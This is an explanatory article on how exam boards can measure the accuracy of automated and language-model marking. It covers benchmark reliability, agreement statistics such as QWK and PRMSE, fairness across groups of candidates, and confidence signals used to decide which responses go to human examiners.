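
Reliability is the share of the variance in observed marks that comes from true marks. Suppose true marks have a variance of 16 and examiners' errors have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two marks). If the errors are unrelated to the true marks, observed marks have a variance of 20, and reliability is 16/20 = 0.80. Marks from two examiners with independent errors of this size would correlate at 0.80.

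Now imagine a machine that gives every response its exact true mark. Its correlation with a single examiner's marks would be

SD(T) / SD(X) = √(16/20) = √0.80 ≈ 0.89.

The machine has made no errors, so the correlation falls 0.11 short of 1 only because of the examiner's errors. Averaging two blind marks halves the error variance to 2, which raises the benchmark's reliability to 0.89 and the ceiling on the machine's correlation with it to 0.94. With five marks, the ceiling is about 0.98. This is the strongest practical reason to pay for more than one mark per response. A board should also keep the separate marks, because it needs them to estimate reliability.

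The same arithmetic applies to claims of "human-level" marking. If a machine's marks correlate with an examiner's at 0.80, and two examiners' marks also correlate at 0.80, the machine's errors are about as large as an examiner's, provided the errors are independent. At 0.84, the machine has about half an examiner's error variance, so a small difference in correlation near the ceiling can represent a large difference in accuracy.

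The ceiling also depends on the sample. If the board tests only mid-range responses, the variance of true marks might fall from 16 to 4 while examiners' errors stay the same size. Reliability would then drop to 0.50 and the ceiling to 0.71.

### When examiners share an error

All of this assumes that examiners' errors are independent, but some are not. Morin and colleagues found that examiners of English language sometimes relied on shortcuts, such as judging by superficial features of the writing or by their impression of the candidate. If most examiners err in the same direction, averaging their marks won't remove the error.

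Suppose half of the error variance in the example comes from the examiners' shared preference for long responses, and length is unrelated to true quality. The two examiners' marks now correlate at 0.90, so their marking looks more reliable than before. The machine that gives true marks still correlates with each examiner at 0.89, but a machine that has learned to reward length as they do reaches 0.95. Averaging the marks of 100 examiners would still rank the biased machine higher, because it would correlate with the average at almost 1, compared with 0.94 for the accurate machine.

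Williamson sets out four possible aims for automated marks: to predict examiners' marks, to complement them, to replicate them with their flaws, or to improve on them. Agreement with examiners can support only a claim of prediction. A board that claims its machine is better than its examiners needs other evidence, such as how well the marks predict results elsewhere, or a panel's close reading of long, weak responses and short, excellent ones.

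There is still a good reason to match the examiners, at least at first, because referral splits the marking between them and the machine. If the examiners are all two marks too generous and the machine is not, some candidates lose marks merely because the machine was confident about their work. If everyone were marked two marks too generously, the grade boundaries could rise to compensate. But if the examiners and the machine both favour long answers, concise candidates lose marks whoever does the marking, and no grade boundary can correct for that. When a board finds an error of this kind, it should correct the mark scheme and the examiners' training, then make new benchmark marks before retraining the machine.

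## Measuring agreement with the benchmark

Once a board has benchmark marks, it can run the automated marker on the same responses and compare the two sets of marks. Several statistics summarise the comparison, and they can give very different impressions of the same marker.

A table from New Zealand shows why. The exam authority, NZQA, uses an automated marker for a national writing test. Each response gets a mark from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria: accuracy, content, language and structure. In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) compared the machine's marks with those of examiners who had not seen them. The table gives the results for the language criterion on one question, with the machine's marks rounded to whole numbers.

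| Examiner's mark | Machine gave 0 | Machine gave 1 | Machine gave 2 | Machine gave 3 | Machine gave 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 53 |
| 1 | 48 | 257 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 329 |
| 2 | 1 | 75 | 319 | 336 | 2 | 733 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 186 | 6,707 | 223 | 7,119 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 189 | 263 | 452 |
| Total | 84 | 351 | 530 | 7,233 | 488 | 8,686 |

Examiners gave 82 per cent of these responses a 3. A program that gave every response a 3 would therefore match the examiners' marks 82 per cent of the time. The next table compares that program with the machine. In the formulas, m is the machine's mark and h is the examiner's.

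| Statistic | Formula | Real machine | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of responses where m = h | 87.3% | 82.0% |
| Adjacent agreement | Share where m and h differ by one | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.587 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 1 − (sum of squared differences / sum expected by chance) | 0.808 | 0 |
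| Mean difference | Mean of m − mean of h | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| Standardised mean difference | Mean difference / standard deviation of h | +0.02 | +0.22 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √(mean of (m − h)²) | 0.36 | 0.59 |

### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is easy to understand, but it mostly reflects performance on the common marks. The machine matched the examiner on 94 per cent of the responses that earned a 3 but only 44 per cent of those that earned a 2. It marked more of the 2s as 3 than as 2. Exact agreement also counts an error of one mark the same as an error of four.

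Adjacent agreement adds some information about the size of errors, but people often combine it with exact agreement into a single figure for marks "within one". This is a very easy test on a scale with only five marks. The real machine was within one mark on 99.9 per cent of responses, and the program that always awards 3 would be within one mark on 95.6 per cent. For its May 2025 exam, NZQA reported 64.9 per cent exact agreement and 99.3 per cent agreement within one mark. Its target for agreement within one mark was more than 90 per cent, which always awarding 3 would have met on the responses in the table above.

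### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance if the two sets of marks were unrelated but each mark stayed as common as it is now. Examiners gave a 3 to 82.0 per cent of responses and the machine gave a 3 to 83.3 per cent, so by chance both would give a 3 to about 68.3 per cent. Adding the other four marks brings chance agreement to 69.2 per cent. With observed agreement of 87.3 per cent, kappa is (0.873 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.587, which means the machine achieved about 59 per cent of the possible improvement over chance.

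Kappa still counts every disagreement equally. QWK penalises each one by the square of its size, in three steps.

1. Square the differences and add them up. In the table, 1,097 responses differ by one mark, seven by two and one by three. The sum is (1,097 × 1) + (7 × 4) + (1 × 9) = 1,134.
2. Find the sum that chance would produce. The expected count in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 8,686. Chance would put 733 × 7,233 / 8,686 ≈ 610 responses in the cell where the examiner gave 2 and the machine gave 3, compared with the actual 336. Multiplying each expected count by its squared difference and adding up all the cells gives about 5,904.
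3. Divide and subtract from one: 1 − 1,134 / 5,904 = 0.808.

Textbook versions, such as the one in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), also divide each squared difference by the largest possible one, here 16, but this factor cancels out. For the program that always awards 3, the actual and chance sums are both 2,978, so its QWK is 0.

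*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a convention under which a QWK of 0.80 or more counts as "almost perfect" agreement. This machine's QWK is in that range, even though the machine gives the wrong mark to more than half of the responses that examiners marked 2.

QWK also depends heavily on how widely the marks are spread. Suppose the board removes the 382 responses that examiners marked 0 or 1, which make up 4.4 per cent of the total. Exact agreement on the rest rises from 87.3 to 87.8 per cent, but QWK falls from 0.81 to 0.58. Those responses accounted for most of the spread, and the machine had been good at telling them from the others. Referral can have the same effect on the accepted marks, as it would if the board sent all 382 responses to examiners.

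The choice of sample therefore matters a great deal. Dong and Darr warn that their sample was not random. It concentrated on responses with low confidence, very low or very high marks, or marks near the pass mark, so none of the figures here describes the exam as a whole.

Some researchers avoid chance correction when marks bunch together. *Exposía* (2026), a study of students' research proposals and peer feedback, reports agreement weighted by squared distance without correcting for chance. This measure is more stable than QWK, but it barely distinguishes a working marker from a useless one. On the New Zealand table, it is 0.992 for the real machine and 0.979 for always awarding 3.

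### Systematic and random errors

A machine that is too generous to everyone can still have a respectable QWK. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that shows why:

QWK ≈ r × 2·SD(m)·SD(h) / [SD(m)² + SD(h)² + (mean difference)²]

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of marks, and the rest of the formula lowers QWK when their averages or spreads differ. Suppose both sets have a variance of 20 and correlate at 0.80. If the machine gives everyone two marks too many, QWK falls only from 0.80 to 0.73.

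The mean difference shows this error. The standardised version divides it by the standard deviation of the examiners' marks, so that a board can compare a 4-mark question with a 40-mark one. Neither version shows errors that cancel out. For example, the mean difference is zero if a machine gives half the candidates two marks too many and the other half two too few.

In the New Zealand figures, rounding hid a gap between the machine's language marks and the examiners'. The machine produces marks with two decimal places, and before rounding its average was 0.10 below the examiners', a standardised difference of −0.17. Rounding turned many marks such as 2.8 into 3, which raised the machine's average to 0.01 above the examiners'. A board should calculate the difference from whichever marks go into the candidate's total.

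RMSE gives the typical size of an error in marks, with extra weight on large errors. It combines systematic and random errors, so it does not show whether the machine is too harsh or too generous. It should also be compared with a baseline, because giving every response the same mark can produce a low RMSE. On a four-mark scale, for example, always awarding 3 can give an RMSE of 0.59.

### Correcting for examiner error

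All of these statistics count the examiner's errors against the machine. Proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, tries to remove them. It estimates how much of the variance in true marks the machine predicts, where the true mark T is the average that an unlimited number of examiners would give:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between m and T) / Var(T)

Nobody can observe T, but a board can estimate both parts of the fraction if two examiners have marked some of the responses independently. The variance of one examiner's errors is half the mean squared difference between the two examiners' marks. To get the two parts, the board subtracts this variance from the machine's mean squared difference with one examiner and from the variance of that examiner's marks.

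In the earlier example, true marks had a variance of 16 and examiners' errors a variance of 4. Suppose the machine's mean squared difference from one examiner is 8. Subtracting the examiner's error variance leaves 4, so PRMSE is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Two examiners would also have a mean squared difference of 8, so a second examiner would score 0.75 too. The machine therefore predicts true marks as well as an examiner does. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends this comparison between machine and examiner.

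Correcting for examiners' inconsistency can make a large difference. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses and compared one machine's marks with those of many pairs of examiners. The machine's average correlation with the examiners ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, depending only on how consistent the examiners were, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

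Estimating PRMSE requires extra marking. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen, double-marked responses, though 500 may be enough if the examiners' marks correlate above 0.65. New Zealand's table has only one examiner's mark for each response, so its PRMSE is unknown. It would be about 0.60 if examiners never erred, and about 0.80 if two examiners differed by one mark on 16 per cent of responses.

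PRMSE also has weaknesses. It treats any bias that all examiners share as part of the true mark, and it is fairly insensitive to a machine that is too generous or too harsh overall. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) shifted the average of a machine's marks on one question in an English test by about 0.175 standard deviations, which lowered PRMSE only from 0.986 to 0.955. They also mention a question on which QWK was 0.86 and PRMSE only 0.25, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

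### How errors add up

Small errors on single criteria can add up to large errors in the total. On the New Zealand question, the machine matched the examiner on 67.6 per cent of responses for accuracy, 83.5 per cent for content, 87.3 per cent for language and 83.4 per cent for structure, but their totals out of 16 matched on only 42.6 per cent. That is close to the 41 per cent of responses on which all four marks would match if the errors were independent.

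The errors were not independent, however. If they had been, the RMSE of the total would have been about 0.9 marks rather than 1.16. One likely reason is that the machine hardly distinguishes between some of the criteria. Across the whole exam, its rounded marks for content, language and structure correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the examiners' marks. If it marks a response wrongly on one of these criteria, it will probably do so on the others too.

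QWK does not show this. It was higher for the total (0.863) than for any of the four criteria because totals are more spread out than single marks.

Systematic errors add up faster than random ones over a paper. On a 20-question paper, a machine might mark each question 0.1 marks too harshly on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.4 marks. On one question, the random error is four times the size of the systematic error. Over the whole paper, the random errors partly cancel and reach a standard deviation of about 1.8 marks, while the systematic error grows to 2 marks. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the related point that agreement statistics measure quality one question at a time, so the usual thresholds may allow more error than a board would accept on a test with many written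 questions.

### Agreement on grades and passes

Candidates need the right grade or pass decision, and agreement on marks is a poor guide to whether they get it. If the machine's totals are never more than two marks out, they can change the result only for candidates within two marks of a boundary. That might be 5 per cent of candidates on one paper and 30 per cent on another.

Agreement rates can vary widely depending on what is measured. In New Zealand's 2024 pilot, the machine and examiners gave the same mark on a criterion 62 per cent of the time and were within one mark about 99 per cent of the time, according to NZQA. They agreed on whether the candidate had passed only about 80 per cent of the time, according to NZQA's 2025 letter. In a study of university marking led by the University of Cambridge, the best AI system at some institutions agreed with human markers about as well as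 markers across the sector agree with each other, but agreement on the degree band was only 35 to 65 per cent.

Overly generous machine marking of even one question can change candidates' performance levels. In the experiment by Casabianca and colleagues, the altered question was worth two of the 23 marks in one version of the test. With the machine's original marks on that question, 98.8 per cent of candidates fell into the same performance level, out of four, as they did with human marks. When the researchers made the machine's marking more generous by over half a standard deviation, that figure fell to 92.2 per cent, though QWK for the question was still 0.78.

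The board should also report wrong passes and wrong fails separately. Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidates should pass, and the machine wrongly fails 20 of them and wrongly passes 60 of the other 300. Agreement on the decision is 92 per cent, but one in five of the candidates who should fail has passed. That would be alarming for a medical licence, though people might worry more about the 20 wrong fails if the exam were for a school-leaving certificate.

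### The 91 per cent claim

The e-Assessment Association reports "more than 91% agreement with moderated benchmark marking" across tens of thousands of responses. It does not name the project behind this figure, but mentions it while discussing entries to its International e-Assessment Awards.

The e-Assessment Association's *AI in Marking* summarises six projects, the winner and finalists in that category. None clearly matches the claim, and none of the summaries gives the figure. The winner, Henley Business School, uses AI to write feedback and leaves the marking to people. The University of North Carolina Greensboro has five language models vote on a mark and flags disagreements for human review, which resembles the referral in the claim. But its summary mentions neither tens of thousands of responses nor the audit trails that the association describes. The association's *2026 International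 e-Assessment Awards Winners announced* (2026), which lists the winners in other categories, does not clearly identify the project either. The project could be an entry from another year.

Without the project's own report, a reader needs answers to several questions before the figure means much.

- Did the marks have to be identical, or only within a tolerance? New Zealand's language marks agreed 87.3 per cent of the time on the strict definition and 99.9 per cent on the looser one.
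- How many marks were available, and how common was each? By Benton's rule of thumb, an examiner would match the definitive mark on a 20-mark essay only about one time in six, but would come within four marks about 94 per cent of the time. Exact agreement of 91 per cent would be astonishing on that essay. On a one-mark question that 90 per cent of candidates get right, it would be almost worthless.
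- Does the figure cover all responses, only those the machine kept, or the final marks after referral? In the running example, the machine was right on 88 per cent of all responses and 96 per cent of those it kept. If examiners marked every referred response correctly, 97 per cent of the final marks would be right. A developer could honestly quote any of the three.
- How often did two examiners agree on the same responses? If the answer is 97 per cent, then 91 is poor. If it is 75 per cent, then 91 is impressive, or the benchmark was not independent of the machine.
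- Who moderated the benchmark, and could they see the machine's marks?

*Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?*, by No More Marking, gives more detail. The company's AI agreed with 3,118 of 3,825 human decisions about which of two scripts was better, or 82 per cent, which the company says is similar to the usual rate between people. Of the disagreements, 90 per cent involved gaps of less than 60 points on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. Guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, so readers can compare the 82 per cent with both chance and human performance. The 91 per cent figure alone doesn't show whether that system is better.

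### Customary acceptance limits

The best-known limits come from a 2012 framework by David Williamson, Xi and Breyer (not the Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper). Casabianca and colleagues describe the limits as widely used.

| Measure | Limit | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| QWK or correlation with examiners | At least 0.70 | The machine accounts for about half of the variance in examiners' marks, since 0.70² = 0.49 |
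| Loss of agreement: QWK between two examiners minus QWK between machine and examiner | At most 0.10 | The machine is not much worse than a second examiner |
| Standardised mean difference | At most 0.15 in either direction | The machine is not much harsher or more generous than examiners |

Each limit rules out some machines that the others would allow. If two examiners have a QWK of 0.95, a machine with 0.75 meets the minimum but falls 0.20 below the examiners, which is far too much. The machine in the earlier example that gave two marks too many had a QWK of 0.73, but its standardised difference of 0.45 was too large.

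New Zealand's language marks meet the limit for QWK, but they meet the limit for the standardised difference only after rounding (+0.02, compared with −0.17 before). Nobody can check the loss of agreement, because only one examiner marked each response. A board that claims to meet the limits should therefore publish its calculations. The Texas Education Agency's 2024 study of combined human and machine scoring at least covered both agreement and severity, using exact agreement, QWK and the standardised difference.

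A minimum of 0.70 is low for a machine that marks alone, since it leaves half of the variance unexplained. According to Williamson, the 2012 framework was aimed particularly at machines used as a second marker, where an examiner's mark reduces the effect of the machine's errors. With referral, most responses have no examiner's mark. However, a machine may fall short of 0.70 only because the examiners are inconsistent.

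Comparisons between the machine and a second examiner are often unfair. Developers tend to measure the machine's agreement with the average of two examiners' marks, then compare it with the agreement between those two examiners. An average contains less error than a single mark, so it is easier to agree with. Uto derives a fairer target, which is the QWK that another examiner would achieve against the average. In the example where single marks have a reliability of 0.80, the two examiners' QWK is about 0.80, but another examiner would reach 0.84 against their average. A machine that scored 0.82 against their average would appear to beat the examiners even though it is less accurate than a single examiner.

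Casabianca and colleagues suggest avoiding machine marks with a PRMSE below 0.70 unless other evidence supports them. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, the decision should depend on the stakes and on how much of the total mark comes from the machine. They studied only one question, so these figures are rough guides. Still, a minimum PRMSE that rises with the machine's share of the total makes more sense for referral than a fixed minimum.

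Meeting an agreement threshold does not show that marks are valid, meaning that they measure what the exam is supposed to measure. Williamson finds this point in both research and industry guidance. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) covers developing and maintaining human as well as automated marking, because good agreement with badly marked responses is of little use. The 2012 framework also includes checks on whether the machine awards marks for what the mark scheme rewards, whether its marks relate to other measures of the candidate's ability, and whether they generalise to different tasks.

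### Comparing groups of candidates

Overall agreement can hide poor marking of a small group. If a machine is right on 70 per cent of responses from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the entry, and on 90 per cent of all other responses, its overall figure is still 89.6 per cent. The 2012 framework therefore repeats the main checks, including agreement, loss of agreement, standardised difference and the accuracy of decisions, for each relevant group.

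QWK is a poor way to rank groups, because it depends on the spread of marks, which may differ between groups. In New Zealand in 2026, exact agreement was slightly higher for Māori candidates than for others (80.7 against 79.1 per cent), but QWK was slightly lower (0.757 against 0.763). Neither gap is large, but a board that looked at only one statistic would draw the wrong conclusion about which group had the higher value on the other.

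A more direct test is whether the machine widens or narrows the gap between groups in examiners' marks. On one New Zealand question, examiners gave Pacific candidates 0.124 fewer marks on average than other candidates, and the machine gave them 0.162 fewer. The machine widened the gap on all four questions, by between 0.024 and 0.038 marks. Dong and Darr found no substantial extra bias in any group, a reasonable conclusion for differences this small, but the consistent direction is worth monitoring because such differences add up across criteria.

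The board should also compare groups using responses with the same benchmark mark. A machine that pulls all marks towards the middle gives weak responses too many marks and strong ones too few. A group with many strong candidates would then lose marks even if the machine gave equally good responses the same mark. If the gap between groups disappears in this comparison, the board needs to fix how the machine uses the scale. If it remains, something else about how the group writes may be affecting the machine's marks.

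These comparisons are uncertain for small groups. With errors like those in the language table, the standardised difference for a group of 100 responses is accurate only to within about 0.12 either way, which is nearly as large as the 0.15 limit. About 600 responses would narrow that to 0.05. A board that finds no significant difference in a group of 50 has therefore learned very little. If it tests dozens of groups and criteria, it should expect a few to look worrying by chance and check those again on new responses.

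The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty by recalculating a statistic on thousands of random samples drawn, with repeats, from the original data. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* used 2,000 such samples for its human markers, but notes that drawing criteria one by one ignores the links between marks on the same answer. Drawing whole candidates is safer because it keeps all of each person's marks together.

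Because referral may catch marking errors more often for one group of candidates than for another, the board needs these comparisons for the machine's marks on all responses, for the machine marks it accepts without referral, and for the final results. If the examiners are unfair to a group, a machine that copies their marking will pass all these tests, so the board also needs a panel to read responses whose wording gives no clue to the candidate's background.

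## Estimating how sure the machine is of a mark

Referral worked well in the running example because the 300 responses with the lowest confidence scores contained 92 of the 120 errors. A real system will do as well only if its confidence scores are usually lower for wrong marks than for correct ones. The table lists seven signals that can provide a score, or at least a reason to refer a response. A "call" in the table is one request to a language model.

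| Signal | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each mark | Probability of the mark given ÷ total probability of all the available marks | One call, plus access to the model's probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The model rates its confidence c from 1 to 10, and the score is (c − 1) / 9 | One call |
| Repeated runs | Runs that gave the most common mark ÷ all runs | One call per run, often 5 to 20 |
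| Panel of models | Models that gave the most common mark ÷ all models | One call to each model |
| Item-response pattern | Gap between the mark given and the mark that the candidate's other answers predict | No extra calls, but the machine must mark the whole exam first |
| Similar responses | How mixed the examiners' marks are on similar responses | Several hundred examiner-marked responses |
| Written review flags | No number: the model lists the parts a person should check, with reasons | One call with a longer output |

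The board also has to define what counts as a "right" mark. This is easy for a one-mark question. On a 20-mark essay, even examiners match the definitive mark only about one time in six. A calibrated confidence score for the exact mark would therefore be about 0.17, and almost every essay would go to an examiner. It makes more sense to estimate the chance that the mark is within the board's tolerance. Most of the research on confidence concerns yes-or-no decisions about short answers, so it is weak evidence about essays.

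### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be too high or too low overall, or they can fail to separate right marks from wrong ones. The next table divides the 1,000 responses in the running example into four bands.

| Confidence score | Responses | Wrong marks | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
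| 0.80 | 100 | 52 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. This marker is well calibrated in the top band but badly overconfident in the bottom one, where marks with a confidence score of 0.80 are right less than half the time. A reliability diagram plots these figures, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. The points lie on the diagonal if a marker is perfectly calibrated and below it if the marker is overconfident.

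Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses in each band:

ECE = (0.4 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.03) + (0.2 × 0.10) + (0.1 × 0.32) = 0.061.

The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, which is 0.32 here. Researchers also use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right mark and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better, and here it is about 0.096.

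Confidence scores can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for referral. If the software gave every response a confidence of 0.88, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero, but the board could not tell which responses to refer. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) reveals this problem. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen right mark has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has 880 right marks and 120 wrong ones, which make 105,600 possible pairs, and its AUROC is 0.84.

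Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if the board has some benchmark marks to spare. Temperature scaling, which the short-answer marking system *CHiL(L)Grader* uses, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision with confidence p, this amounts to

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T)), where L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Setting T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 1.5, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.88 and 0.80 becomes 0.72. In the example this lowers the ECE only from 0.061 to 0.053, because it also lowers the top band's scores, which were already correct. Platt scaling is more flexible because it replaces L/T with aL + b. Setting a to 1.46 and b to −2.10 turns the four scores into about 0.99, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.48, and the ECE falls to about 0.02.

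Neither method changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC is still 0.84 and the same 300 responses still score lowest. Ranking therefore matters more than calibration when a board chooses a signal for referral, because rescaling can correct poor calibration later but not poor ranking. The board still needs good calibration to predict how many errors the accepted marks will contain. It should fit the scaling on one set of benchmark responses and test it on another.

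### Asking the model once

The probability the model gives each mark seems the most natural signal of its confidence. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" a probability of 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, its confidence in "yes" is 0.90 / 0.96, or about 0.94. However, when a language model explains its reasoning before giving a mark, the reasoning has in effect already settled the mark. The probability then mainly shows how firmly the mark follows from the text before it, so it can be high even when that text contains a misreading.

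The alternative is to ask the model for a confidence rating along with the mark. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence, probabilities and agreement over five runs. Seven freely downloadable models judged whether science answers met a criterion, using about 22,750 answers from three collections. Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, against 0.229 for repeated runs and 0.235 for probabilities. The researchers therefore recommend asking the model how sure it is.

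That recommendation depends on using the raw scores. Stated confidence is not clearly better than probabilities at ranking marks by how likely they are to be correct. Averaged over the three collections, the larger models had an AUROC of about 0.63 for stated confidence, 0.64 for probabilities and 0.55 for repeated runs. A board that can rescale its scores therefore has little reason to prefer stated confidence to probabilities, unless it uses one of the commercial providers that do not reveal the probabilities.

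None of these figures is far above 0.5, and the practical results were poor. To keep the error rate among accepted decisions within 10 per cent, the best-calibrated model could accept only about 20 per cent of decisions on its best collection. With a 5 per cent limit, no model could accept more than 19.5 per cent. These models are much weaker than today's strongest, which may do better.

The scores also bunched near the top, with 86 per cent of all stated confidences and probabilities above 0.8, although the models were right only about three-quarters of the time. A board that set its threshold at an intuitive value such as 0.5 would refer hardly any responses, so it has to look at the distribution of scores first.

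### Marking the same response several times

If the same model marks a response five times and gives it 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the most common mark accounts for 60 per cent of the runs, as it would with 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Two other measures distinguish between these sets but rank them in opposite order. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the marks, where p is the share of runs that gave each mark. It is 0.67 for the first set and 0.95 for the second, so the second looks more doubtful. The gap between the shares of the two most common marks is 20 percentage points in the first set and 40 in the second, so the first looks more doubtful.

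Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared 14 measures of this kind on 14 questions or question sets, including short essays, using 14 models and five runs per response. Entropy was best on average at separating right marks from wrong ones, just ahead of the simple share of runs. Both beat more elaborate methods that compare the wording of the model's explanations. The best measure varied more between questions than between models, so a board should test its choice on its own questions. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) rescaled entropy to make it easier to read, so that 0 means five identical results and 1 means five different ones.

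Marking the same script several times can reveal results that depend on chance. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 435 handwritten geometry scripts four times. For 94.7 per cent of candidates, all four runs agreed on whether they had passed. The other 23 candidates would have passed or failed depending on the run, so an examiner should look at their scripts.

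*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong et al., 2026) describes a complete system that uses agreement between repeated runs to decide which answers to refer to human graders. Three small models each marked answers from 46 students to 130 coding exercises and open questions, marking each answer 20 times. The system assigned the most common mark and used the share of runs that gave that mark as its confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold on the first of five assignments and tested it on the other four, using marks from four human graders for the referred answers. Marks with low agreement were more often wrong. Referral improved accuracy and cut the time people spent marking by 40 to 90 per cent compared with marking everything by hand.

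The improvement in accuracy may look larger than it was. The benchmark was the most common mark among the four graders, and the same graders supplied the marks for referred answers, so each grader was partly measured against their own marks. The researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger set of models that included GPT-5, and suggested that large reasoning models might make human review unnecessary. That is a bold conclusion to draw from one programming course with 46 students, and it would need testing on a high-stakes exam.

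### Why a repeated mark can still be wrong

Each mark that a machine gives can be split into three parts:

mark on one run = benchmark mark + steady error + random error.

The random error changes from run to run, so repeated marking reveals it and averaging reduces it. The steady error is the same every time, so if the model misreads a word or misapplies the mark scheme, 20 runs can give 20 identical wrong marks and a confidence score of 1. An answer written to manipulate the software can also produce the same wrong mark on every run.

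Models often seem to repeat the same error when they mark a response again. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested models on 900 students' conversations about maths problems at Khan Academy, an online education provider. GPT-5.4's repeated decisions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94, but a single decision agreed with the human benchmark at only 0.70. A majority vote over seven runs raised that to 0.71, and none of the four models tested this way gained more than 0.02. Cost was a smaller obstacle, since 1,000 calls cost between $0.27 and $6.12 at March 2026 prices, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. At those prices, making a million such decisions five times each would cost between about $1,350 and $30,600.

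*Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, a study of medical exams, shows a smaller gap. GPT-5 had a QWK of 0.85 with its own earlier marks and 0.77 to 0.79 with the human majority. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 0.93 and 0.88 to 0.90.

The results from Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues give a rough idea of how many errors this signal can miss. All five runs agreed on 89.5 per cent of decisions, but about a quarter of all decisions were wrong. Even if every split decision was wrong, these would account for less than half of the errors. The runs were unanimous on the rest, so no threshold on this signal could have caught them.

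The problem may be worse for essays. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five leading models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. Adding examples of marked essays to the prompt moved the models' average mark close to the human average and narrowed the spread of marks, but the models' ranking of the scripts remained almost unrelated to the human ranking. Inconsistent human marking may explain part of this. Still, a model that gives nearly every essay a similar mark will also tend to give the same essay a similar mark each time, and an exam board could easily mistake that consistency for confidence.

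### A panel of models

Using several different models should help, because one model may not make a mistake that another makes every time. The University of North Carolina Greensboro's voting panel of five models relies on this. The e-Assessment Association's summary describes marks the models agree on as "highly accurate", but gives no figures.

The study behind the panel is *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026), by Xue and colleagues. According to Frohn, it used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-3-plus to mark short responses. Having one model vote five times raised QWK by less than 1 per cent. Combining the five models did better, but average QWK was no higher than 0.60, below the customary minimum of 0.70. Both descriptions could be true if the panel is much more accurate when its models agree than when they split.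 To judge the system, a board would need to know how often the models agree and how often the mark they agree on is wrong.

The reliability of a unanimous decision depends heavily on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five models gets 20 per cent of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, only about 0.1 per cent of unanimous decisions will be wrong. If instead 10 per cent of responses mislead all five models and the remaining errors are independent, each model still gets 20 per cent wrong, but about 17 per cent of unanimous decisions will be wrong. Models trained on similar text and given the same ambiguous mark scheme probably do share some errors. Korthals and colleagues nevertheless found that pooling their three models' marks gave better referral than using one model, so using several models still seems worthwhile.

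### Comparing a mark with the candidate's other marks

Item-response models, which exam boards use to analyse test questions, offer a check that does not depend on the model's own certainty. They estimate the chance that a candidate will earn a given mark:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of earning the mark, and a is how sharply the mark separates strong candidates from weak ones. The software estimates all three from the machine's marks on the whole exam. If the machine gives a share s of the available credit, the risk is the gap |s − p|. A large gap means the mark is surprising for that candidate.

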